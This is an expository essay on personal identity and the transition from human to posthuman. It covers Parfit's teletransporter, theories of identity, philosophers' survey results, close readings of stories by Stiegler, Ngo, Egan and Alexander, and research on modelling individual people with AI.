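# From Human to Posthuman: Transition Stories, Personal Identity and Plausibility

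## Posthumans and the question of personal survival

A posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. Philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers have applied the word to people who stay young for centuries, people whose brains work jointly with computers, and uploads, which are human minds running on a computer or other artificial hardware. In near-future fiction, characters usually become posthuman in steps. A character comes to rely on an AI assistant, gets a brain interface, replaces parts of the brain with artificial ones or copies the whole brain, and perhaps merges with other minds. At any step, a reader can ask whether the original person has survived.

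The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" greatly above the maximum that a current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and to other people. Since one capacity is enough, a woman who stayed vigorous to the age of 300 would be posthuman even if her mind were ordinary. A man whose implant restored normal hearing would not be posthuman, because his hearing would still be within the current human range.

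Bostrom imagines the change from human to posthuman as gradual. At first a person concentrates better, remembers names when they are needed and gets more out of music, all within the normal human range. Much later the same person celebrates a 170th birthday, invents new art forms and speaks a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. Bostrom calls beings in between "transhuman". Literary theorists such as N. Katherine Hayles use "posthuman" differently, to mean a way of rethinking what a human is, in opposition to the humanist picture of a unified and autonomous self. This sense of the word does not require enhanced capacities.

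Bostrom's definition of a posthuman doesn't specify its origin. A posthuman could be a person who has grown into one, a copy of a person, or a new being with no human past. Bostrom therefore separates the claim that it could be good to be posthuman from the claim that it could be good for us to become posthuman. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, an ordinary person, and Bloggs may agree. But Bloggs would not necessarily benefit from becoming Haydn, because a process that wiped out all his memories, goals and personality might end his existence and put someone else in his place.

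### Person, character and humanity

Stories of transition raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the person survives, that is, whether anyone at the end is the same individual who was there at the beginning. The second is whether the person's character survives, meaning their temperament, values, attachments and the story they tell about their own life. The third is whether humanity survives, either as a species or through an unbroken line of succession from present humans.

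Whether a person survives, whether their character survives and whether humanity survives are separate questions that can have different answers. A religious convert may keep little of their earlier character and still be the same person, with the same debts and the same mother. A perfect copy of someone might have their whole character and yet be somebody else. Humanity has so far outlasted every generation of its members, so its survival doesn't depend on any particular person's survival.

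The question about the person concerns numerical identity, the relation of being one and the same thing. In everyday speech, "identical" can also mean exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. About 1 in 200 early embryos splits into twins, which a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes as alike in quality but numerically distinct. Numerical identity doesn't require likeness either, since a woman of eighty is the same person she was as an infant, despite differing in almost every respect.

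Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man with a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin is a functional isomorph of the man, meaning that its parts play the same causal roles as the parts of his brain, and Chalmers supposes that it has the same conscious states too. The man would survive the twin's death, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would die, and the twin's survival might at most be some consolation. So if someone leaves a biological brain behind, reproducing their organisation in a machine, however exactly, doesn't by itself make the result that person.

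Chalmers splits the question "will I survive?" into whether the later being is conscious at all and whether it is me. Philosophers have mostly debated the second question using cases in which nobody doubts that the later being is conscious.

### The teletransporter

The standard case comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose discussion of identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) opens with a journey to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in the traveller's body, destroying the brain and body in the process. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where a machine builds a body to the same pattern out of new matter. The person who steps out looks like the traveller, seems to remember pressing the button, and takes up the traveller's plans. Either the traveller has survived and reached Mars very quickly, or the traveller has died and the person on Mars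 is a replica.

Biological accounts of identity, which tie a person's survival to that of a brain or a living organism, imply that the traveller is dead. Eric Olson defends the version known as animalism. The University of Southampton's *Personal Identity* page summarises it as the view that people are fundamentally animals of the species *Homo sapiens*, which normally acquire psychological capacities as they develop and may lose them through injury or illness. The teletransporter destroys one such animal and assembles another. Animalism fits the beginnings and ends of life well, since it allows that each of us was once a fetus and might one day lie in an irreversible coma. It is harder to accept in stories where two people seem to exchange bodies, because many readers feel sure that each person has gone where the memories went, while animalism implies that each has stayed with their original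 body.

Psychological accounts support those readers' view. They hold that a person at one time is the same as a person at another if the right psychological links join them. These accounts descend from John Locke, who tied a person's identity over time to consciousness and memory. Teaching slides from the University of Notre Dame list some attractions of the view: it allows for waking up in a different body, removes any worry that losing bits of matter might end a person, and seems to allow for life after death.

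Parfit divided psychological accounts by what they allow to cause the psychological links. The narrow view requires the normal cause, which in practice means that the same brain must carry the mind forward. The wide view accepts any reliable cause. Parfit's widest view accepts any cause at all, but it gives the same verdict as the wide view on a reliable teletransporter. The traveller's memories reach Mars by radio, so the traveller dies on the narrow view but survives on the wide one. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025) describes a patient with hours to live who can choose either a scan, after which a computer runs the recorded mind and controls a new body that has no brain, or a risky transplant of the living brain into such a body. A narrow theorist should take the transplant whatever the odds, because the scan offers no chance of survival. A wide theorist who thinks the computer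 would be conscious can pick the safer operation. Animalists have trouble even with the transplant, since a brain being moved between two bodies isn't obviously an animal.

A wide theorist can also answer the case of Chalmers's twin. The twin's mental states match the man's but weren't caused by them, whereas the replica on Mars has its memories because the traveller had them first. A wide theorist can therefore agree that the twin is another person and still hold that the traveller arrives. The twin case rules out the cruder idea that likeness is sufficient, but narrow and wide theorists still disagree about whether a causal route through a scanner and a radio beam is good enough.

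On further-fact accounts, a person's survival requires something more than any combination of bodily and psychological continuity, traditionally the persistence of a soul. If the soul of someone who uses a teletransporter goes to the new body, the traveller survives. If it doesn't, the replica is someone else or nobody. Observers couldn't tell which had happened, because the replica would behave the same way in either case. Critics see this as the view's main weakness. Its defenders can reply that the question "will it be me who wakes up?" seems to have a definite answer even when every fact about cells and memories is known, and that rival accounts have trouble explaining why.

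On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer account, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, adopts this view for uploads and stresses that it lets a person continue as one being at most, which rules out branching. With the original body gone, the replica on Mars has no rival, so the traveller survives, assuming a replica is close enough. If the scanner had left the body intact, the person on Earth would be the closest continuer and the replica only a copy. The replica itself is the same in both cases, and Chalmers reports the usual complaint that whether a person survives then depends on facts about somebody else.

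### Continuity, connectedness and what matters

Thomas Reid raised a difficulty for Locke's account in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging, and as an old general he remembers his exploits as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. If identity consists in direct memory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy. That is a contradiction, because identity is transitive (if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*).

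Modern psychological theories avoid it by distinguishing two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a particular day, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief. It comes in degrees and isn't transitive. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. Parfit set a threshold for these chains. Two days in a life are strongly connected if the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in the lives of nearly all actual people, and continuity requires a chain in which each step is strongly connected to the next. The general is barely connected with the boy but is continuous with him by way of the officer. Over a very long life, the gap between the two relations could grow much wider.

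A theory of identity has to use psychological continuity rather than connectedness, because only continuity is transitive, as identity is. But a person thinking about their own future may care about connectedness at least as much. A distant successor who remembers nothing of their present life and shares none of their aims offers little comfort, even if an unbroken chain of psychological connections links the two.

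Parfit went further and argued that what matters in survival is relation R, not identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he thought that any cause would do. His main argument uses fission, in which one person is followed by two with equal claims to be the original. The original can't be identical with both, yet neither successor lacks anything that ordinary survival provides. Parfit also thought that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no further fact. On this view, someone who knows everything about those events on Earth and on Mars already knows what happened to the traveller, and the remaining question of whether the replica is really the traveller is about how to use a word.

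It follows that the teletransporter is about as good as ordinary survival, whatever we say about identity. Parfit accepted that ordinary survival is also about as bad as being destroyed and replicated. He said he found this liberating, but others have taken it as a reason to reject the argument. A person who is afraid to enter the scanner fears having no more experiences, and knowing that the replica will have the right memories may not calm them. Believers in further facts will say that this fear is about something real. Brown objects on different grounds, holding that the closest-continuer account answers Parfit's challenge and leaves identity with its usual importance.

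Whether identity or relation R matters makes a practical difference in transition stories. If identity matters, each step either preserves the person or does not, and someone who wrongly judges that a step preserves them will not survive it. If relation R matters, a step can preserve more or less of what a person has reason to care about, and some steps may be worth taking even if some of that is lost.

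### How philosophers divide

Two large surveys have asked professional philosophers about these questions. One was the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which 931 philosophers answered. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) published the results in *What do philosophers believe?* About 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. *Who Are You?*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, gives the raw counts for the teletransporter question as 337 for survival (36%), 290 for death (31%) and 304 for other answers. A note in Chalmers gives 38% for survival, which doesn't match these counts.

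The same note breaks down respondents' verdicts by their theory of personal identity. Among those who held a psychological view, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death. The figures were 12% and 70% for those who held a biological view, and 33% and 47% for those who believed in a further fact. The 22% weren't necessarily inconsistent, since a narrow psychological theory, unlike a wide one, implies death, but the survey didn't ask which version respondents held.

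The 2020 survey drew 1,785 respondents from a much broader population than the 2009 survey. It was also the first to ask directly about mind uploading, which it described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* page warns against comparing the 2020 totals with those from 2009. The middle column below allows a fairer comparison because it covers only departments like those in the 2009 survey and counts answers the same way.

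| Accept or lean toward | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | 33.6% | 37.0% | 43.7% |
| Biological view | 16.9% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Further-fact view | 12.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Teletransporter: survival | 36.2% | 36.0% | 35.2% |
| Teletransporter: death | 31.1% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Uploading: survival | not asked | – | 27.5% |
| Uploading: death | not asked | – | 54.2% |

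Opinion in comparable departments hardly changed in eleven years. The broader population is more pessimistic about surviving the teletransporter, and about twice as many people in it think uploading is death as think it is survival. The uploading figures come from 1,016 answers, many from people who chose to answer extra questions, but counting only people required to answer the question makes the result slightly more pessimistic.

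Fewer philosophers think a person would survive uploading than think a person would survive the teletransporter, probably because uploading preserves less. Chalmers points out that the teletransporter preserves a person's physical organisation, whereas an upload keeps only the functional organisation, in a different material. A philosopher who thinks they would survive being rebuilt from new atoms may still doubt that a computer could be conscious. The correlations in the 2020 data fit this reading. Belief that one would survive uploading correlated more strongly with belief that one would survive the teletransporter (0.65) than with willingness to attribute consciousness to AI systems (0.36).

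Philosophers disagree about how much these verdicts should count as evidence. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, many philosophers now distrust such cases, largely because experiments seem to show that people judge them inconsistently, perhaps through cognitive bias. A majority for "death" is stronger evidence of what philosophers find believable when they read a one-line description than of what would happen to the person in the scanner.

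## Two stories that follow one person from human to posthuman

Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" and Richard Ngo's "The Gentle Romance" each follow one character from an ordinary human life to a posthuman one. Stiegler is an American software developer. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stiegler, Marc*, his story appeared in the April 1989 issue of the magazine *Analog* and predicts the Singularity, a supposed future point at which technology changes too fast for people to keep up. It became the title story of his 1990 collection, whose publisher describes technology as a "gentle seducer". In a mailing-list message, *Re: BOOK: EarthWeb*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) called the story one of the first and best short stories about the Singularity.

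Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *The Gentle Romance* with Asimov Press in January 2025. It later became the title story of a collection of 22 stories, due out in December 2025. In his closing note to the story, Ngo names Stiegler's story as an inspiration. In *Book Announcement*, he says the stories in the collection are connected by the struggle to hold on to identity through radical technological change.

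### Stiegler's story

*The Gentle Seduction* opens near Mount Rainier with a woman of 25 who works with trees and a man called Jack, almost 33, who works with computers. Jack tells her about the Singularity. In his account, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, people will face problems nobody can yet imagine, but everyday problems will fade away, and she will be immortal. He thinks this is at least a hundred years off, and he doesn't expect to see it because heart trouble runs in his family. She doesn't want to live forever.

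The woman in Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction* has children and grandchildren, and the technology reaches her gradually. Leveau-Vallier (2016) lists the stages as headbands, nanobots (microscopic machines), rejuvenation and immortality. Each one worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter", a phrase Stiegler repeats. She no longer needs a phone book after glancing through it once. She looks 32 again, travels in space and eventually communicates with aliens.

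By this stage she does many things at once, and a constant undertone of singing holds her mind together. A MetaFilter discussion, *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010), takes its title from that line. The singing is Stiegler's answer to the question of what makes many simultaneous activities the work of one mind. The answer is incomplete, because the members of a choir can share a tune without being one person.

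Jack dies before any of this can save him. She learns he had designed the technology with people like her in mind, because he remembered how much it frightened her. Late in the story she re-creates him in some form; one reader says she rebuilds him, while another describes a shrine. One MetaFilter reader was surprised that Jack hadn't arranged to have his body frozen. If neither his brain nor a scan of it survived, she could restore only what left a trace elsewhere, such as in her memory or in old records. On the narrow psychological view, the new Jack is somebody else. Even someone who holds the wide view could doubt that he is Jack, since another person's memories are a poor record of thoughts he never shared.

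### Ngo's story

Ngo's unnamed protagonist is a lonely programmer who owns augmented reality glasses, which overlay images on what he sees. He leaves the built-in AI assistant off for months because he hates the idea of something watching and judging him. He eventually turns it on because every app has its own AI and none of them can use the others' data. Soon he talks to the assistant every day and finds people tiring by comparison. He laughs when it tells him that he will one day live in virtual worlds as a posthuman and will look back and love his present self.

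A college friend then shows him a faster way to use the assistant, which sends her messages as abstract colours and shapes instead of words. After a month of practice he rarely needs text. A pattern beside each friend reminds him of their last few conversations, and he starts going out with colleagues and joins a book club. At work he can see the structure of a whole program at a glance, but he now takes in more than he has time to think about.

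To deal with this, he subscribes to a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. It starts with everything his glasses have recorded. Whenever he solves a problem, it asks him what summary would have most helped an earlier version of himself, and it learns to predict his answers. At first it predicts his thoughts a few minutes ahead, and later it tells him how he will handle a difficult meeting. He calls it his meta-self. It talks to him as harshly as he talks to himself, so he records gentler messages for a few days. It becomes kinder, which makes it easier for him to be kind too. He sends it to meetings in his place, and in time he regards it as part of his mind.

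Some of its phrasing still sounds alien to him, so he buys a scanner that uses ultrasound to read thoughts in real time. Now the meta-self extrapolates from his brain activity as well as his behaviour, and it picks up thoughts he barely notices. His insecurity and his wishes to be respected, good and desired each get a voice, and he learns to talk to them. The psychotherapist Richard Schwartz, whom Ngo also thanks in his closing note, developed a similar therapy that treats the mind as a family of parts. As his inner conflicts ease, the man makes friends and meets Elena at a writing event. He asks her out a few hours later, after his meta-self prompts him.

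Over the next few years, a portable headset records the firing of individual neurons and builds a model of his whole brain. He can now run copies of parts of his mind on remote computers, where they read what he has no time for. Repeatedly starting these copies and shutting them down bothers him, since they might know what is happening to them and be afraid. He would feel better if he could keep their memories, but the headset can't write to his brain. After weeks of thought, he has surgery to implant a "neural lace" that can. He now remembers what each copy did and seems to experience two streams of consciousness at once. He goes on thinking while his body sleeps, and when he marries Elena, he watches the ceremony from a thousand angles.

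Ten years later his meta-self runs on hundreds of processors, and his biological brain is a small and slow part of it. He shifts more and more of his thinking out of his brain, until he feels more alive with his body asleep than awake. He and Elena then decide to give up their bodies. They lie in a hospital holding hands as their bodies fall into "a final sleep", and he "barely feels the transition".

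Without bodies, the two can access almost all of each other's memories, skills and emotions. After a few months they hold a second wedding, at which they join their minds as tightly as the two halves of a brain. From here Ngo replaces "he" with the singular pronoun "ze". Ze traces zir two minds back to infancy, works out ways of combining them and picks three of these combinations to become zir children. The children constantly copy and rejoin themselves, and they soon live in places too strange for their parent to follow.

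Ze also finds old friends, some of whom now think together as a single hivemind while keeping their individual identities. Ze hesitates to join because part of zir has always wanted to be exceptional, but ze decides that ze wanted this only in order to belong somewhere, which the hivemind offers directly. Much later, the hivemind can't agree on whether to help colonise the stars, so it splits temporarily to let each original member choose. Ngo now calls the protagonist "he" again. The man is alone in his own mind for the first time in decades, and it feels strange and lonely. He decides at once and is sure that Elena will choose the same. Then he thinks of the cynical young man he used to be and finds that he loves him, as the assistant had predicted.

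| Step | Operation | Gain | Continuity in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stiegler** | | | |
| Headbands and nanobots | She wears one device and takes others into her body | New mental powers, such as absorbing a phone book at a glance | Normal cause, if machines now carry some of her memories |
| Rejuvenation and immortality | Technology reverses her ageing | Health and unlimited time | Connectedness between distant parts of a very long life |
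| Many activities at once | Her mind divides its work, with singing to unite it | Far more thought and action | Unity of a single mind |
| Re-creating Jack | She makes a new Jack, or a likeness of him | Some return of a man who mattered to her | Any continuity between the old Jack and the new |
| **Ngo** | | | |
| Glasses and assistant | An AI watches his life and advises him, later in images | Social ease and faster work | Character only |
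| Meta-self | An AI predicts his conclusions and acts for him | Better decisions and fewer meetings | Character, and whether the judgements are his |
| Brain scanner | A machine reads his thoughts and gives his drives voices | Self-knowledge and friendship | Character |
| Partial copies | Computers run copies of parts of his mind | Attention in many places | Survival of the copies when they stop |
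| Neural lace | An implant writes the copies' memories into his brain | One memory of many activities | Normal cause of memory |
| Brain as bottleneck | He moves most of his thinking to computers | Speed and new skills | Role of the brain in his mental life |
| Death of the body | His body dies and the rest of his mind runs on | Freedom from a slow brain | Survival of the organism and the brain |
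| Merger with Elena | They join their minds | An end to separation | Numerical identity, since two become one |
| Children | Ze combines infant versions of the two minds | A family | Lineage continuity, since the children are new people |
| Hivemind | Ze joins zir thinking to that of friends | Belonging | Boundaries between individuals |
| Return to being alone | The hivemind splits into its original members | A choice of his own | Identity between this man and the one who merged |

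### How the characters come to agree

At the start of both stories, someone describes the posthuman outcome to a character who doesn't want it. Jack tells the woman and the assistant tells the programmer, so neither could later say they hadn't been told. Both reject the whole change when they hear about it, then accept it in parts.

Stiegler's heroine loses her worries about each device only after using it, so her approval always comes from someone the device has already affected. She may have found that she likes it, as a nervous swimmer might after getting into the water, but her approval would look the same if the device had removed her ability to be bothered by it. Several MetaFilter readers disliked how Jack keeps correcting her about what she feels while she never objects. One of these readers still liked the idea of changing gradually while remaining oneself, and thought it made the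 Singularity more palatable.

Ngo's protagonist does more of his thinking beforehand. He waits months before turning on the assistant and weeks before getting the implant, and safeguards make him check every change to his memory two or three times. One defender of the story points out that the characters can reflect before each step and are under only mild pressure to keep up with others. His boss, for instance, never hints that he will lose his job without the upgrades.

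Most of his decisions, however, fix problems that earlier steps caused. The picture language brings in more information than he can think about, so he gets the meta-self. The meta-self sounds slightly alien, so he gets the scanner. He feels guilty about his copies, so he gets the implant. Once so much of him runs on computers, his brain is too slow, so he gives it up. Each fix is sensible given the changes he has already made. Ngo shows him comparing where he started with where he is heading only in the early conversation in which he laughed at the idea.

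He also spends the least time on the step that most needs thought, giving up his body. He could take off the glasses or switch off the scanner, and even the hivemind breaks up at the end, but he can't get his body back. Ngo describes weeks of indecision about the implant but none about the hospital. The story's defender assumes that many people in this world had thought hard about personhood before giving up their bodies, which may be true, but the story doesn't show this.

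### Survival, or a loss nobody notices

On a psychological view of identity, changing in small steps helps the characters survive. A man who changes over decades, keeping his memories and plans each time, easily passes Parfit's test of day-to-day links. He might have failed if he had gone from the glasses to the hivemind overnight. A psychological theorist can therefore say that gradual change preserves the person, rather than merely making a loss harder to see. This reasoning covers the story up to the second wedding, which raises the separate problem of two people becoming one.

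On a biological view, the size of the steps makes no difference, because the man is an animal and the animal dies in the hospital. How the transition felt isn't evidence against this, since a new being that began at that moment with all his memories would also remember a smooth transition. His love for his younger self at the end shows only that whoever is thinking remembers the young man and is grateful to him, and people can feel that way about a grandparent.

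The ending does show direct links between the young man and the being who comes out of the hivemind. The being remembers the loneliness of the young man's life, and while still part of the hivemind ze had argued for colonising the stars out of nostalgia for his old dream. A chain of connections could be unbroken without any such links between its two ends. Ngo nevertheless writes that ze is by then "a very different person". In ordinary speech that can mean a change of character, and the story doesn't require a stronger reading.

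Readers of Ngo's story disagree about whether its characters survive. The defender quoted above thinks they do. In his view, someone who slowly augments himself with AI tools carries "the pattern of you" into the new hardware, and it helps that the man gathers his copies' memories into one place. The man's pattern changes a great deal, so this argument works only if a pattern can survive gradual change. The defender adds that even if the couple did die, the beings who replaced them care about much of what he himself cares about, and that worse successors are easy to imagine. This second point could comfort someone who cares about the future in general, but it wouldn't help someone who was afraid of dying.

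Another reader thinks that the couple handed over more and more of themselves until they could do nothing but die, and that what continued was at best a copy. This reader grants that the result might be "qualitatively" the couple, meaning exactly like them, but denies that it is "quantitatively" the couple, meaning numerically identical to them. A third reader suspects that one of them died earlier, when they still had bodies but were already sending thoughts directly to each other. Ngo compares their minds at this stage to trees with intertwined roots. The third reader, who grew up near forests, remarked that neighbouring trees kill each other all the time and wondered which of the two had "spiritually died". Ngo replied that trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent enough to cooperate, and that in his story AI supplies most of the skill that people lack.

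Readers also disagree about how the gradual telling affects them. One commenter at Asimov Press liked how small each step was when the destination was so alien, and another went from slight repulsion to some emotional understanding. Hacker News readers were similarly divided over Stiegler's story. One had kept it bookmarked for years as a vision of the future and credited it with changing his mind. Others called it propaganda or compared it to boiling a frog, which supposedly stays in the pot if the water heats slowly enough. One suggested writing its opposite, in which humanity slides into serfdom and escapism by equally pleasant steps. Such a story would be easy to write, so a reader's feeling of ease at the end is weak evidence that the character has survived the change.

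An Asimov Press reader who called Ngo's plot "the story of an AI, not a human" objected to the comparison with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. The reader argued that a house built from a ship's planks isn't the same ship, or a ship at all. This objection differs from a biological theorist's because the house contains all the original material but lacks the ship's structure and use. It therefore applies even if every part of the man's brain survives. The same reader thought the change began long before the hospital, when the man took AI into his own thinking.

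## Letting a model of yourself think for you

If Ngo's protagonist began to change when he took AI into his thinking, the change began before any of his neurons were removed or copied. A model that has learned from his behaviour does a growing share of his thinking. The animal obviously survives, so a biological theorist has no reason to think that anyone has died. It is less clear whose thinking this is, and whether a good enough model could be the person, or part of the person.

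### How to model a person

An engineer who wants to model someone starts with a record of their behaviour, such as messages, interview answers or choices in games. The engineer hides some of the choices and has the model predict them from the rest. Where a prediction is wrong, a training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. With language models, engineers call this fine-tuning. A method that takes less computation leaves the model unchanged and puts the record into its prompt, the text it processes before answering. Finally, the engineer extends the model to situations the record doesn't cover.

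*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a data set for this last step, with 261,551 decisions by 591 people across 12 psychological tasks. Its model uses a person's choices in one task to predict what they will do in another. Earlier large data sets didn't follow the same people from task to task, so models trained on them learned how people in general behave. A model is most likely to go wrong in situations its record of past choices doesn't cover, because two models can fit every past choice but predict different next ones.

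Correction stops working once the person acts on the model's predictions. Suppose a man lets his model choose his replies to messages. His record then fills with the model's choices, which the model will predict very well. A falling error rate therefore no longer shows that the model is becoming more like him.

### Egan's jewel

Greg Egan's story *Learning to Be Me* (1995), first published in 1990, takes this kind of training to its limit. Almost everyone in the story grows up with a small computer called the jewel inside their skull. The jewel receives everything the senses take in but has no control over the body. A device called the teacher samples certain neurons and compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's. Whenever they differ, the teacher rebuilds the jewel slightly until the thoughts match.

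The jewel can last a billion years, and most people "switch" to it in their early thirties, before the brain declines. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body and turn off the teacher, and for a week a computer compares the nerve signals from the jewel with those from the brain. The surgeons then scrape out the brain and replace it with spongy tissue that can't think.

As a teenager, the narrator decides that a brain and a jewel that think identically are one person with a spare part, like someone with two kidneys. Later he fears that switching is death. Friends who have switched can't reassure him, because their jewels have spent decades learning to say exactly what the friends themselves would say. He and his wife Daphne agree to switch on the same day, but he runs away from the hospital. She switches and writes to him that she is "exactly the person I've always been", but the jewel would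 have written that whether or not Daphne had survived.

At 28 he finally books the operation. Two months before it, he is shopping online and decides to buy some apples, but his hand moves on to the next item. He can feel his body but can't move it. He realises that nobody could have switched him, since that would take surgery on millions of nerve fibres. The teacher has broken down, and he is the jewel. He has never controlled the body, and his wishes matched its movements only because the teacher kept correcting them.

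From then on the two minds drift apart. The man falls in love with a woman called Cathy, for whom the jewel feels nothing. After the switch, the jewel controls the body and the man is trapped. The jewel sweats, trembles and pulls at the monitoring cable, sure that the hospital will notice the mismatch and restart the teacher, which would erase the jewel's mind. The neurologist and Cathy think he is just nervous. The surgeons destroy the brain on schedule, and the jewel guesses that the hospital found the discrepancy and quietly got rid of the man, the only witness.

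For 28 years, the body's behaviour was compatible with two accounts of who was there. There may always have been two minds, or there may have been one mind, supported by both the brain and the jewel, that split when the teacher failed. The narrator considers both possibilities and can't choose between them. Better measurements of behaviour wouldn't have helped him, because the outputs matched on either account. Measurements of the sampled neurons wouldn't have helped either, because the teacher was already matching thoughts as well as speech.

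Theories of identity can address what the measurements leave open, but they give different answers. A biological theorist would say that the man dies in the hospital and a machine takes his place. Because the jewel, unlike Chalmers's twin, got its memories from the man through the teacher, a wide psychological theorist can treat the breakdown as fission, after which one of the two successors is killed. A closest-continuer theorist may have to say that the trapped man lives on as the jewel, if 28 shared years make it close enough.

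### Part of the mind, or a replacement for it

Unlike Egan's jewel, which has no effect on anyone's thinking until the switch, an assistant that gives advice affects its user's thinking from the first day. Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998) implies that such an assistant could become part of its user's mind. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue that any process we would call thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens outside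 it.

They didn't mean that a library is part of the mind of everyone with a library card. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

- He has it with him whenever the information would matter.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were less sure of the last condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the whole argument, saying that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. Even if the argument about beliefs works, it doesn't imply that conscious experience extends into the notebook.

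In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012) told a short story, now known as "The Whispering Earring", about an earring that advises its wearer. It first tells every wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion and starts giving advice about major decisions. The advice serves the wearer's own happiness and is always better than what the wearer would have thought of. Soon it also covers breakfast and bedtime. Eventually the earring switches to a language of hisses and clicks that specify single muscle movements, which the wearer makes by reflex. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted taking its advice, and most ended up rich and well loved. When priests prepared their bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and planning,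 had wasted away.

The earring easily meets the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. It is always there, its advice comes at once, and the wearer trusts it completely. But these conditions only measure how much a person relies on a tool, not whether that reliance is healthy or erodes the person's own thinking. The earring fails only the fourth condition, which Clark and Chalmers were unsure about, because the wearer never thought of the advice or accepted it beforehand.

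One reader of the original post wasn't troubled, and asked who cared which being was living such a good life. Alexander replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and then lived their life better than they would have.

The essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* (2026) gives a fuller defence of the earring. It argues that the wearers still live recognisable human lives after the neocortex has gone, so something must be storing their memories and personality, and the earring is the only candidate. The earring may therefore be closer to an upload, or to an artificial limb for the mind, than to a parasite. The author compares it to the stimulants he takes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which help him do what he already wanted to do. He also reads the earring's opening warning as a form of informed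 consent.

Commenters on the essay answered that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. Another said that a scientist who can predict an ant's behavior doesn't have an ant living inside them. These replies weaken the inference from the missing neocortex. To give good advice, the earring needs detailed knowledge of what the wearer wants and remembers, but it doesn't have to reason as the wearer would, and if it did, it would make the wearer's mistakes.

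The jewel and the earring differ most clearly in what changes when the device and its owner don't match. In Egan's story the teacher adjusts the jewel to fit the brain, bad decisions included, while in Alexander's the wearer changes to fit the earring. A tool that extends someone's mind should leave them able to disagree with it. Otto can cross out the address in his notebook if he finds that the museum has moved, but a long-term wearer of the earring has nothing left to check its advice with. Taking the device away is a poorer test, because Otto would be lost without his notebook, just as Inga would be without the part of her brain that stores addresses.

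By these standards, Ngo's meta-self is at first similar to Otto's notebook, because it learns from conclusions its owner has reached himself. It becomes more like the earring as he lets it act without checking it.

### Rebuilding a person from records

A model trained on someone's behaviour could outlast them. Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for building an upload of a person from records, which might include brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. He thinks a superintelligent AI could reconstruct much of a person even from limited records, because human minds share so much structure. In his example, an optimist would say that a good enough reconstruction of Einstein is like Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would say it is at best like the survival of a copy.

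A biological theorist has to be a pessimist, because Einstein's brain stopped working in 1955. So does a narrow psychological theorist, as in the case of Stiegler's re-created Jack. For a wide theorist, the answer depends on where each part of the new mind came from. If Einstein described a holiday in a letter, a memory rebuilt from that letter has a causal route back to him, because his own memory caused the letter. If the AI fills a gap with a memory of a breakfast that a man like Einstein would probably have eaten, the memory may be accurate but has no such route. A reconstruction could therefore be convincing and still consist largely of plausible guesses. Someone who cares about relation R more than identity could say that a reconstruction preserves Einstein to the extent that its contents come from him.

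Chalmers notes that a closest-continuer theorist might accept reconstruction as survival, at least if the original is gone. The theory has an awkward result if two laboratories rebuild Einstein equally well from the same archive, because neither reconstruction is then the closest. A believer in souls couldn't tell whether Einstein had returned, just as with the traveller on Mars. Chalmers plans to keep writing about uploading in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

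### How well models imitate particular people

Language models can already roughly imitate living people from records. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then asked language models to answer survey questions as each person would. To measure how consistent people are, they had the participants answer the same questions again two weeks later. The 2024 version of the study reported that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers.

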